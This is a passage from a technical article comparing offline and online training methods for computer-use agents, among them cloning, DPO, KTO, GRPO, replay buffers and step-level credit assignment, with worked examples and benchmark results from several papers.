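Because the agent finishes the run itself, the method keeps only alternatives that the agent can follow up successfully. It discards even a good first action if the agent can't complete the task from there.

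They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and handles files through text, with no desktop screenshots. On 103 questions from the GAIA benchmark, the agent's score rose from 35.9% to 49.5%. Verification produced far fewer pairs but better results:

| How the method selected pairs | Pairs | GAIA score |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores and verification | 671 | 49.5% |
| Verification only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
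| Step scores only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

The gap between the top two rows is about one question, so the step scores mainly save effort. Verification makes a difference of about six questions, even though it uses a sixth as many pairs as scoring alone. Building the verified pairs took about 168 million tokens per round beyond the initial runs, compared with 141 million for scoring every step without verification.

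Results also depended on which model produced the two responses. At the same critical steps, pairing the stronger model's successful actions with the agent's failures gave 49.5%, while pairs taken entirely from the agent gave 42.7%. A log from a single policy, such as the 24 runs, supplies only the second kind of pair unless another model adds alternatives.

One successful rerun doesn't prove that the new action caused the success. Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of passing from a certain screen whatever it does next. If the system tries five alternatives once each, there is a 76% chance that at least one run passes. The step scores should remove many useless alternatives, but a stronger test would also rerun the original action several times and compare the pass rates.

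All this requires a live environment that can return to the middle of a run, as does restarting failed runs for cloning. EvoCUA's comparison of logged runs doesn't need such an environment, but the cause of the failure remains a guess.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. In the first example, the preferred response gained 2 nats and the rejected one lost 1. If they instead lose 3 and 10 nats, the gap is −3 − (−10) = 7, σ(0.7) is 0.668, and the loss is 0.403. This is lower than the earlier 0.554, even though the preferred response is now about a twentieth as likely as it was before training.

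*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones. A shift from clicking the centre of a button to clicking slightly left of centre is harmless, but a shift to clicking a different menu makes the agent worse even though its training loss improves.

Displacement can be severe even in very small experiments. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time to prefer the answer "Sure" to "Yes". The average probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, while answers including "No" and "Never" became more likely. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because most pairs contained two refusals and training moved probability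 away from both. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports displacement on held-out test data, so the effect isn't confined to the training pairs.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the two responses similarly, so that making the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. Step pairs for computer use look vulnerable, since two clicks on the same screen may differ by only a few digits. However, similar wording was a poor predictor in their experiments, so a developer can't identify the risky pairs by comparing text. Their similarity measure also tended to be higher when the rejected response was longer, which suggests that whole-run pairs with long failures may be at risk too. None of these experiments involved computer-use agents.

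The most common remedy adds the cloning loss on the preferred response:

L_total = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w | c)

In the worked example, the second outcome has a DPO loss 0.151 lower than the first, but its preferred response is 5 nats less likely. Any λ above 0.151/5, or about 0.03, gives the first outcome the lower total loss. Chen and Yuille used a λ of 0.5. When they removed the term weighted by λ, their 2-billion-parameter model's score on the original tool-use tasks fell from 90.9% to 72.5%. They had trained the model by cloning before DPO, and without cloning it scored zero because its outputs didn't follow the required format.

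Another option is to remove troublesome pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar internal representations, after adjusting for length. Filtering and the cloning term both prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more brought the problem back. Such a strict filter is impractical for a small log, since 5% of task B's 12 pairs is less than one pair.

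Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the training software should plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, because a graph of the loss alone would show steady improvement in both worked examples.

### KTO: passes and failures without pairs

Most of the 24 logged runs can't form ordinary pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh et al., 2024) could use all ten passes and 14 failures, because it only needs each response to be labelled desirable or undesirable.

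With Δ as before, the losses for the two kinds of response are:

Passed: w₊[1 − σ(β(Δ − z))]

Failed: w₋[1 − σ(β(z − Δ))]

The reference point z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference policy. The software computes z from each training batch and replaces any negative value with zero. The weights w₊ and w₋ balance the passed and failed runs. With ten passes and 14 failures, setting w₊ to 1.4 and w₋ to 1 gives the two groups the same total weight.

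Suppose β is 0.1, z is 1 and both weights are 1. A passed response that has gained 2 nats has a loss of 0.475, and a failed response that has lost 1 nat has a loss of 0.450. If the passed response instead loses 3 nats, its loss rises to 0.599. A fall in the failed response's probability can't offset this increase within the same term, as it can in DPO. KTO therefore penalises displacement more directly, although updates on failed responses can still lower the probability of similar successful ones.

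The drawback of using unpaired data is that the normalising term doesn't cancel. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that with a single response per context, the method has to learn this term explicitly. KTO instead uses its shared reference point, which doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each task, so a routine pass on A counts as much as a rare pass on B. All eight failures on C push the agent away from what it did there, even if the script is broken and some of those runs were correct. Applied to whole runs, KTO also has the same credit-assignment problem as DPO.

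### Pairs scored by a model judge

A developer can also create pairs by sampling several responses to one stored screenshot and having a model grade them. In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025), Luo, Cobbley and colleagues at Intel and Thoughtworks did this for UI-TARS-2B, an agent small enough to run on a personal computer. They took screenshots and instructions from the AGUVIS dataset, which includes the correct next action. They sampled ten responses for each screenshot and its instruction, then gave GPT-4o the correct action and had it grade the responses from 0 to 100.

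One version of the training data paired the correct answer with every response that scored below 80. Another paired the agent's own responses with each other, preferring the higher score. A third combined the two. The table gives average success rates on OSWorld over three evaluations:

| Training data | Limit of 15 steps | Limit of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.91% | 8.83% |
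| Correct answer against low-scoring response | 9.18% | 9.01% |
| Higher-scoring against lower-scoring response | 8.46% | 8.88% |
| Both sets | 9.33% | 8.24% |

In the 15-step tests, the combined data raised the score by the equivalent of about nine tasks out of 369. With 50 steps, the gains almost disappeared, and the combined version did worse than the original. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over longer runs, but hardware also failed during some of the 50-step tests. Another plausible reason is that each training pair covers only one step from a dataset, so the agent gets no practice at recovering from screens that its own mistakes produce.

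Comparing responses from the same screen satisfies DPO's shared-context condition, but it doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is good. Most of the original model's responses scored close to zero, so in many pairs the preferred response could be graded 20 and the rejected one 5, when neither would complete the step.

### Pairs from guided successes

Hard tasks often produce failures but no successes to pair with them. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Scale AI for software-engineering agents, creates successes by giving the agent hints. The agent first tries to repair a program without help, and unit tests check the result. If it fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a hint using the known solution and the error messages. The hint can include a plan, an explanation of what went wrong and the location of the code to change. The agent starts again with this hint,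 and if it passes, the guided success forms a pair with the unguided failure.

On the 817 training tasks, hints raised the average number of successful attempts from 138 (16.9%) to 165 (20.3%). Da and colleagues sampled repeatedly and also used runs from the stronger model, which gave them 4,093 successful runs to pair with failures. After a short cloning stage and one round of DPO, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct improved from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The same procedure without guided pairs reached 19.8%, and cloning alone reached 20.8%. The differences among these three scores are weak evidence that hints help or that DPO improves on cloning, because the standard deviations are about 3.5 points.

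The training pair uses the original problem description without the hint as the shared context, because the two responses would otherwise answer different prompts. But an agent that knows where an error is may go straight to the right file, and training then encourages a jump that an agent without the hint has no reason to make. To limit this, the prompt for guided attempts instructs the agent to explain its reasoning as if it had no hint. In a separate test, cloning scored 16.8% with guided runs and 20.8% without them. Da and colleagues think the model overfitted to the hints.

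For task C, a hint might be to leave out the second file's header row when joining the .csv files. If the agent then passed twice, the developer could pair those runs with the eight existing failures to make 16 pairs. The developer would need live desktops to collect the new runs. The hint would also have to give information that the agent could find for itself, or DPO would train it to guess an unstated requirement of the script.

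## GRPO on stored runs

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no pairs, because it compares each run's score with the average score for its task. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems. The method is designed for fresh runs. The current policy attempts a task several times, trains on those attempts for one or a few updates, and then makes new ones.

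GRPO therefore doesn't apply directly to a log. Developers have adapted it by weighting logged runs by their advantage, by adding stored successes to groups of fresh runs, and by keeping only the logged screens and sampling new actions for each one.

### The group advantage

For a group of G runs on one task, the advantage of run i is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

On task B, the line-spacing task, two of eight runs passed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.

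On task A every run scores 1 and so does the average. On task C both are 0. All sixteen runs therefore have an advantage of zero, and they contribute nothing to the update. (The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If one run in eight passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, each pass gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65.

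### The clipped objective

GRPO maximises:

J_GRPO(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₖ min(ρᵢₖAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₖ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)Aᵢ)

The outer sum covers the runs in the group, and the inner sum covers the nᵢ tokens that the agent wrote in run i. The importance ratio ρᵢₖ is the probability of token k under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the run. For a fresh run, the ratio starts at 1, and the first update raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to the run's advantage.

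The clip function limits how far one batch of runs can move the policy. Lu and colleagues set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.3. If a token in a passed run had a probability of 0.50 when the agent wrote it, it stops affecting the update once training raises that probability above 0.65, because the ratio then exceeds 1.3. A token in a failed run that also started at 0.50 stops affecting the update once its probability falls below 0.40. The limit applies only in the direction training is pushing the token, so if other updates have made a token from a passed run less likely, training can still raise its probability.

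Many versions of GRPO also include the KL penalty from the objective behind DPO. Lu and colleagues removed the penalty, so they didn't have to keep a reference model in memory.

### What subtracting the average adds to cloning

The single-decision version of task B from the cloning section shows the difference. In that example, S, the direction that makes a run more likely, was 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure.

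Cloning's estimate matched the true gradient of 0.1875. Leaving out the scaling step for now, GRPO weights each run by R minus the group average, instead of by R alone:

- The two passes contribute 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 1.125.
- The six failures contribute 6 × (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.375.

The total is 1.5, and dividing by eight gives 0.1875. The result is the same, but a quarter of it now comes from failed runs that cloning would discard.

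This helps when the sample is unrepresentative. If three of the eight runs pass, cloning estimates the gradient as 0.281 and GRPO as 0.234. If only one passes, the estimates are 0.094 and 0.109. GRPO is closer to the true value of 0.1875 in both cases. On task A, cloning moves the policy towards the eight logged passes, but GRPO does not.

GRPO's average includes the run being judged, which makes the unscaled estimate too small, by an eighth on average with eight runs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes LOOP, a relative of GRPO that compares each run with the average of the others. Under LOOP, a pass on task B gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 instead of 0.75.

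Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts. A task with pass rate p contributes a gradient of roughly ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), so tasks with pass rates of 10% and 90% get equal weight, about 1.7 times that of a task at 50%. Per-task averaging in cloning gives more weight to the 10% task than to the 90% task.

### What goes wrong with old runs

These calculations assume that the runs come from the policy in training. Suppose a developer keeps training on the same eight runs, with their advantages but without importance ratios, until the policy opens the Format menu 90% of the time. S is now 0.1 for a pass and −0.9 for a failure. The contributions to the update have changed as follows:

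| Probability of opening the menu | From the two passes | From the six failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (when the runs were made) | 2.60 | 0.87 | 3.46 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 3.12 | 3.46 |

Nine-tenths of the update now comes from discouraging a mistake that the agent makes only one time in ten. Cloning's updates would have shrunk as the passed runs became likely, but this one never does. In the example, it at least moves the agent in the right direction. In a real model, however, the failed run's thoughts and clicks share most of their wording and many of their targets with successful ones, so making them less likely indefinitely can damage the successful ones too.

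Clipping the importance ratios prevents this, but it also ends the training early. With Lu and colleagues' limits, the passes stop having an effect when the menu's probability reaches 0.325, and the failures stop when it reaches 0.40. The eight runs can therefore raise that probability from 0.25 to about 0.40 and no further.

Many logs don't hold the probabilities needed for the ratios. A developer who still has the behaviour policy's weights, the token IDs and the sampling settings can recompute them by running the stored text through the old model. This is impossible if the runs came from a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. The usual fallback is to compute the "old" probabilities with the current model, so that every ratio starts at 1. Training then runs without errors, but it treats the old runs as if the current model had just produced them.

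GRPO's correction is inexact even with complete log-probabilities. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) gives the exact correction, which weights a run sampled from another policy by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole run. That ratio is the product of all the run's token ratios, so if each of 400 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the weight is 1.02⁴⁰⁰, or about 2,750. GRPO instead applies each token's ratio separately. A ratio of 1.02 is well inside the clipping limits, so GRPO treats the run almost as if the current policy had sampled it. Ding's software also uses clipped per-token ratios, and he does not claim that the resulting gradient is unbiased.

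The full product would be almost unusable. One run with a weight of 2,750 would dominate its group, while a run whose tokens all had ratios of 0.98 would have a weight of 0.0003. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that whole-run ratios on stale data make the gradient estimate extremely variable, and that clipping them controls the variance but introduces bias.

*AREX* (2026), a paper on a research agent, gives each step a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios, which keeps long and short steps on the same scale. For computer use, this could hide important changes. Suppose a step has 40 tokens, and the policy has become three times as likely to choose one coordinate token while the probabilities of the other 39 haven't changed. The step's ratio is then only 3^(1/40), or about 1.03.

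### Weighting logged runs by their advantage

The simplest adaptation keeps the log fixed and multiplies each run's log-probability by its group advantage. This is close to advantage-weighted regression, an older method that imitates every logged action with a weight of e^(A/β). DigiRL (2024), an early system for training phone agents, used a simplified form that estimated each step's advantage with learned value models and imitated only the steps above a threshold.

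The exponential form gives every action a positive weight, so it never directly lowers an action's probability. With β at 1, task B's passes get a weight of 5.65 and its failures 0.56, so the agent also imitates the failures, at a tenth of the strength. An advantage of zero becomes a weight of 1, so the agent would imitate all eight failures on task C. A developer using this form should leave out groups with no passes.

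Signed advantages avoid that problem, since A and C get zero weight. But they bring back the endless push against failures. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, studied this on stored solutions to mathematics problems, with eight per problem. They used rewards of +1 and −1 without a group average, so an all-fail problem would still push the model down. Their baseline multiplies each update by the response's current probability, adjusted for length:

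J(θ) = E[R × π_θ(y | x)^(1/n)]

As a wrong solution becomes less likely, its weight in training shrinks. Oh and colleagues argue that this protection comes too late, because correct and incorrect solutions share many intermediate steps, which training may already have suppressed by then. In their tests, correct solutions became less likely along with incorrect ones, and the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eventually dropped abruptly.

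The fix weights wrong answers by their projected probability under the policy. To make the projection, it takes the change in the model's raw scores since the start of training and adds λ times that change to the current scores. Suppose there are two possible one-token answers, and the probability of the wrong one has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. With λ at 2, its projected probability is 0.07, so it gets a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.3, and the push against it eases much earlier. The fix raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base, but only from 29.7% to 30.9% for the Llama model.

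Training on desktop logs probably has the same weakness, since weighting whole runs also penalises the sound steps in failed ones. Oh and colleagues didn't test interface agents, though, and mathematics solutions contain no screenshots to distinguish one context from another.

### Adding stored successes to fresh groups

A developer with live desktops can keep training GRPO on fresh runs and use the log when none of them pass. In ARPO, Lu and colleagues store passed runs by task in a buffer. When all eight fresh runs on a task fail, they replace one randomly chosen failure with a stored pass. The group would otherwise have provided no training signal, but now the pass has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures have −0.38 each.

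The buffer has a fixed size and discards its oldest runs when full, so that stored runs don't come from a policy too different from the current one. Training ended with an average reward of 0.75 with the buffer and 0.65 without it. If that average includes the passing runs inserted from the buffer, part of the gap comes from inserting them rather than from a better policy.

The buffer can help only on tasks that the agent has passed at least once. In the 24-run log, it would hold passes for tasks A and B but none for task C. The buffer also magnifies the effect of a wrong verdict, because a false positive can be reused every time all the runs in a group on its task fail, and it gets the largest advantage in the group each time.

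Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adjudicate*, add stored successes to every group instead of only the failed ones. Their model judges whether products match shopping queries, with no computer use, but their procedure would suit any task with a verifier:

1. Train a model with ordinary GRPO.
2. Use the result to make 16 attempts at each problem, and store up to eight successes.
3. Go back to the model from before GRPO and train it again, with eight fresh runs and two stored successes per group.

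If two of the eight fresh runs pass, adding two stored passes makes the total four in ten. The advantage is then +1.22 for a pass and −0.82 for a failure, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 without the stored runs. The group average no longer estimates the current policy's pass rate, so the advantages are calculated as if the task were easier than it is.

Shu and colleagues compute the old probabilities with the model at the start of each update and do not correct for the policy that produced the stored runs. Accuracy still rose from 82.8% to 83.3%, and from 82.4% to 83.1% in a version of the system without debate between models. Doubling the number of fresh runs helped less than adding stored ones. The comparison favours replay somewhat, because the stored runs required a complete earlier round of GRPO and another 16 attempts per problem.

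*EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the online successor to EvoCUA, also replays passing runs from difficult tasks. It combines them with tasks at a learnable level and a controlled share of impossible ones.

Stored passes can also be reused in supervised training, which needs no probability ratios. In *COMPUTERRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained desktop agents that can call programming interfaces as well as click. After hundreds of GRPO updates, progress stalled and the agent's actions became less varied. They then collected the passed runs that GRPO had used, sampled some for each task and trained the agent to imitate them. The runs came from many versions of the policy, so they contained different ways of doing the same task.

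In a test with Qwen2.5-14B, the first round of GRPO raised the OSWorld score from 31.9% to 42.0%. Cloning the earlier passing runs left the score almost unchanged at 41.5% but made the agent's actions more varied, and a second round of GRPO then raised it to 45.8%. When Lai and colleagues continued GRPO without the cloning stage, resetting only the reference policy, training rewards were lower. This supports their explanation, since extra training alone didn't produce the same improvement.

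### New actions on logged screens

*PRO-CUA* keeps each logged context (the instruction, the history and the latest screenshot) and replaces the logged action with several new thoughts and actions sampled from the current policy. A scoring method marks each sample as good or bad without executing it, and GRPO compares the samples for the same context. Because the samples come from the current policy, their ratios start at 1 and the log doesn't need to include probabilities.

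One way to score a proposal is to compare its action type, typed text and coordinates with those of the action in a passed run. Suppose the logged agent clicked Format on a screen from task B. Of eight proposals for that screen, five click Format, one uses a keyboard shortcut that works equally well, and two click the wrong menu. Only the five Format clicks match. Each gets an advantage of +0.77, while the shortcut gets −1.29, the same as the wrong clicks.

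PRO-CUA instead uses a process reward model, which assesses whether the proposed action would advance the task. Its input is the instruction, the earlier actions and the screenshot, with a mark where the proposed click would land. If it accepts the shortcut as progress, six proposals pass and each gets +0.58. The model can also score proposals on screens from failed runs, where no reference action exists. In the 24-run log, at 30 steps per run, matching could use the 300 screens from passed runs, while a process reward model could use all 720, including the 240 from task C.

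In a direct test on the same successful runs, the process reward model beat matching by about two points. A small open model worked about as well as GPT-5-mini in this role, even though it accepted over 70% of proposals and GPT-5-mini accepted only about half. Subtracting the group average removes much of the effect of a lenient or strict judge, but it can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of action.

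Scoring only the action also gives the policy more freedom than cloning, because any thought that leads to a good action gets credit. Cloning trains the model to reproduce the logged thought word for word.

A process reward model ties the reward less closely to the outcome than matching does. Matching uses the verifier's marks to determine which runs supply reference actions, but a process reward model doesn't use them in the reward at all. It has to predict what a click will do without access to the next screen, so it can reward an action that looks sensible but doesn't advance the task.

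PRO-CUA is also only partly offline. In each of ten rounds, the current policy attempts 256 new tasks on live websites to collect fresh screens. A developer with a fixed log could run the optimisation stage alone, but as the policy improved, it would need training on screens that the log doesn't contain.

### How old the data can be

Most research on stale data concerns asynchronous training, in which some machines collect runs while others update the model, so the runs arrive a few updates late. *GAC* (2026) argues that importance ratios only partly correct for this, because the runs still come from situations an older policy reached.

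*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) divides the responses into two groups. Some systems limit the age of the data, and others change the objective to tolerate it, for example by relaxing the clipping limits or reducing extreme weights. *DORA* (2026) gives a simple form of age limit. If v is a policy's version number, a run may enter training only when:

v(current policy) − v(behaviour policy) ≤ K

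It also computes each run's ratios against the policy version that produced it, since one batch can contain runs from several versions. Lai and colleagues use a small buffer for the same purpose. On a fixed log, such a rule would end training after K updates.

Other results suggest that K can be large. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested μ-GRPO, where μ sets how far training may run ahead of its data. Training remained effective with μ at 1,024 and added stabilising measures. On coding tasks, μ-GRPO cut the total time from 98.9 hours to 45.7 without lowering performance. GRPO without the stabilising measures did consistently worse on equally old data.

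So a model can still learn from old runs, but ordinary GRPO is a poor way to train on them. This differs considerably from Xue and colleagues' position that iterative training needs strictly on-policy data. Their group has since moved towards allowing older data with EvoCUA-1.5, which trains asynchronously with a limit on staleness.

These findings apply only partly to a stored log. The experiments mostly used mathematics and code, where the model writes one long answer and no screen changes in response. They also kept replacing old runs with newer ones. A stored log is fixed, so the policy moves further from it as training continues, and the probability ratio can't make up for screens missing from the log.

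### One mark spread over many steps

GRPO gives each run a single advantage, but computer-use training often splits runs into individual steps. In the objective above, the factor 1/nᵢ gives every run the same total weight regardless of its length. Copying the run's advantage to each step and training on the steps separately gives more total weight to runs with more steps.

Suppose task B's two passed runs take 14 steps each and its six failures take 35 each. Lai and colleagues and Xue and colleagues handle this differently:

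| Method | Each passed step | Each failed step | All passed steps | All failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run's advantage copied to every step | +1.73 | −0.58 | +48 | −121 |
| ComputerRL | +2.74 | −0.37 | +77 | −77 |
| STEPO | +0.124 | −0.016 | +3.46 | −3.46 |

The balance between positive and negative advantages matters more than their overall scale, because the learning rate can compensate for scale. Copying each run's advantage to all of its steps gives failed runs two and a half times as much total weight as successful ones, only because failed runs are longer.

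Lai and colleagues' ComputerRL gives a reward of 1 to each correctly formatted action that contributes to a passed run and 0 to every action in a failed one. It takes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group rather than over the runs. This restores the balance between positive and negative advantages, but every step of a pass still gets the same advantage however long the run was. A 28-step pass therefore has twice the influence of a 14-step pass, and training does not favour finishing sooner.

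Xue and colleagues' method, Step-Level Policy Optimization (STEPO), divides the run's advantage by its number of steps:

Aᵢₜ = Aᵢ/Tᵢ

Each step of a 14-step pass gets +0.124, and each step of a 28-step pass gets half that, so training favours shorter solutions. Among failures, each step of a 10-step run gets −0.058 and each step of a 35-step run only −0.016. Xue and colleagues describe this as encouraging the agent to explore longer when it is failing. The smaller penalty could also teach an agent to continue aimlessly until it runs out of steps, which would be a problem on impossible tasks.

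STEPO needs a lot of compute because it multiplies the number of model updates, and Xue and colleagues suggest that training on only the key steps might work as well. EvoCUA-1.5 used STEPO in a full online system and reached 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 56.7% for the earlier EvoCUA-32B. The new system also changed the choice of tasks and the training infrastructure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from STEPO.

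Neither ComputerRL's normalisation nor STEPO's division identifies the step that caused a failure. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also trains on single steps but weights the advantages by the task's success rate. On OSWorld and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, it learned faster than run-level GRPO from the same number of samples.

Another approach trains a second model to estimate the chance of success from each point in the run. *T2SPO* (2026) gives the standard calculation, in which an intermediate step's credit is the change in that estimate:

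δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

With the discount factor γ at 1, opening the right menu might raise a value model's estimate of the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.60. That step would then get a credit of +0.35, even if the agent later failed. GRPO was originally attractive because it didn't need this second model, whose estimates can be wrong.

### When every run fails

When every run in a group fails, the rewards are identical and GRPO has no differences to learn from. These groups come from the tasks that the agent most needs to learn. In mathematics, the standard remedy is to drop such groups and sample other problems. Lu and colleagues consider this wasteful on desktops, where runs are slow and passes are rare, so they selected tasks before training. They ran UI-TARS-1.5 on every OSWorld task 16 times and kept the 128 tasks that it passed at least once. Training on these tasks gave higher rewards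 from the start than training on the full set, but the selection excludes the hardest tasks.

More attempts can turn an all-fail group into a mixed one. Chen and colleagues keep a running record of each task's pass rate and allocate more attempts to harder tasks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, collect more runs than they need and select a group that includes both passes and failures. All the runs still come from the current policy, but the selected group overstates the policy's pass rate. If one run in 16 passes and the developer trains on that run and seven of the failures, the group's pass rate is 12.5%, while the rate across all 16 runs is 6.25%.

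Wu and colleagues get a training signal from failures, using only runs that already exist. They train software-engineering agents and use the policy being trained as the judge. It compares two failed attempts at the same task, with the known solution as a guide, and chooses the one that made more progress. The system combines these choices into a score for each run, then converts that score into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. A passing run keeps its reward of 1, so no failed run can outrank it.

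On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3-14B's score from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps, and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the ranking itself seems to have helped. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.1 points, less than the spread between evaluation runs of its baseline.

The limit of 0.15 offers less protection if the developer uses GRPO's standard scaling. Suppose one of eight failures gets +0.15, another gets −0.15 and the other six get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.075 gives the best failure an advantage of +2, which is more than a real pass gets on task B. LOOP's unscaled comparison would give it only +0.17.

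Ding's method creates successes instead. When all the runs on a mathematics problem fail, it briefly trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on the known solution. The model tries again with the adapter attached, and any correct answers replace failed ones in the group. GRPO then updates the original model, and the system discards the adapter. The method produced at least one correct answer in about 43% of all-fail groups and raised scores by an average of 3.8 points across 16 comparisons using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Unlike a buffer of old passes, it can help with problems the model has never solved. On desktops, it would need a demonstration of the task and a live machine for the new attempts.

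For task C in the 24-run log, ranking the failures is the only one of these remedies that needs no new runs. A judge could rank an attempt that opened both .csv files above one that opened neither. Before trying any of the remedies, the developer should open a few of the saved files, because if C's script is at fault, ranking or resampling would only train the agent further on a bad check.

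## What happened when the methods were compared

Researchers have compared filtered cloning, DPO and GRPO several times, but most of the experiments changed more than the method. The GRPO agent often trains on newer runs than the DPO agent, or gets a reward for each step while the DPO agent gets one for the whole run. Either difference could make one agent score higher even if the training objectives were equally good.

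### Five methods on the same desktop tasks

The most direct comparison on desktops comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS-1.5 with five methods, using the same OSWorld tasks and the same number of runs for each. For DPO, they picked one passed and one failed run at random for each task and compared the two whole runs. GRPO collected fresh runs during training, and ARPO added its buffer of stored passes to GRPO.

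| Training | OSWorld score | Approximate tasks passed, out of 369 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 23.5% | 87 |
| Filtered cloning | 21.8% | 80 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 83 |
| KTO | 24.6% | 91 |
| GRPO | 26.0% | 96 |
| GRPO with replay (ARPO) | 27.3% | 101 |

Cloning and DPO made the agent slightly worse. KTO improved it slightly, and the two live methods did best. Lu and colleagues conclude that optimising directly for the verifier's reward gives a stronger learning signal than offline preferences.

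The age of the data is another possible explanation. GRPO's later runs came from an agent that had already improved, so they included the mistakes it was still making. The offline methods had no such runs. The DPO version was also weak because it paired whole runs at random, which penalises the many sound steps in each failed run. KTO can learn from unpaired runs, which may be why it did better than DPO.

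The main results table gives ARPO a different score, 29.9%, for the same starting agent and benchmark, but the same 26.0% for GRPO. The benefit of replay is therefore either 1.3 or 3.9 points, and Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. In the main table, they also report results for an older agent that had already been trained with DPO. Its score rose from 15.6% to 18.3% with GRPO and to 20.4% with ARPO, so the live methods helped both agents.

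### How much could be chance

If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GRPO's 26.0% on 369 tasks, this is:

√(0.26 × 0.74/369) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The other scores have nearly the same error. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a gap must exceed about 6.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. No gap in the table is that large. ARPO's lead over cloning is 5.5 points, and GRPO's is 4.2. Only the 6.4-point gain in the main results, from 23.5% to 29.9%, narrowly passes the threshold.

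This test is too strict in one respect, because all the agents attempted the same tasks. Whether a lead is significant therefore depends on how often the two agents' results differed. GRPO passed about 15 more tasks than cloning. If their results differed on 55 tasks, that lead would be about twice its standard error (√55, or 7.4) and just significant. If they differed on 110, it would not be significant. The total scores aren't enough to tell which number is closer to the truth. The calculation also leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be substantial.

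The experiment is therefore weak evidence that GRPO on fresh runs beats cloning and whole-run DPO on stored ones. It can't be used to rank cloning, DPO and KTO. The cloned agent passed about seven fewer tasks than the original agent, and the DPO agent about four fewer. These differences are too small to establish that either method makes the agent worse.

### Training tasks and held-out tasks

The 128 tasks that Lu and colleagues selected for training all came from the 369 in the benchmark. Even GRPO's full gain of nine tasks could have come from tasks that the agent had practised. To test this, they trained on 32 of the selected tasks and held out the other 96:

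| Training | 32 training tasks | 96 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% (14 tasks) | 55.2% (53 tasks) |
| GRPO | 68.8% (22 tasks) | 52.1% (50 tasks) |
| ARPO | 81.3% (26 tasks) | 56.3% (54 tasks) |

On the training tasks, ARPO's gain of 12 tasks is too large to attribute to chance. On the held-out tasks, GRPO lost three and ARPO gained one, but the standard error of each score is about five points. The test therefore showed no clear benefit or harm on new tasks. It didn't include cloning or DPO, so it doesn't show whether they generalise any better.

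*ComputerSD* (2026) later reported a similar pattern for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking after GRPO training on some of OSWorld-Verified's task categories. The score on those categories rose from 40.5% to 48.2%, but on the held-out categories it fell from 23.0% to 21.6%. On a separate benchmark, WindowsAgentArena, it rose from 19.2% to 23.3%. Some of what the agent learned evidently carried over to another operating system, even though it didn't help with unfamiliar kinds of task in OSWorld.

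### Cloning and GRPO on live websites

*PRO-CUA* compares cloning with GRPO over ten rounds. In each round, every method collects new runs with its current policy, so the data is equally fresh for all of them. Cloning and rule-based GRPO, which rewards actions that match the logged one, use only passed runs. The full method, which uses a process reward model, also uses screens from failed runs if the agent finished and gave an answer.

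The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

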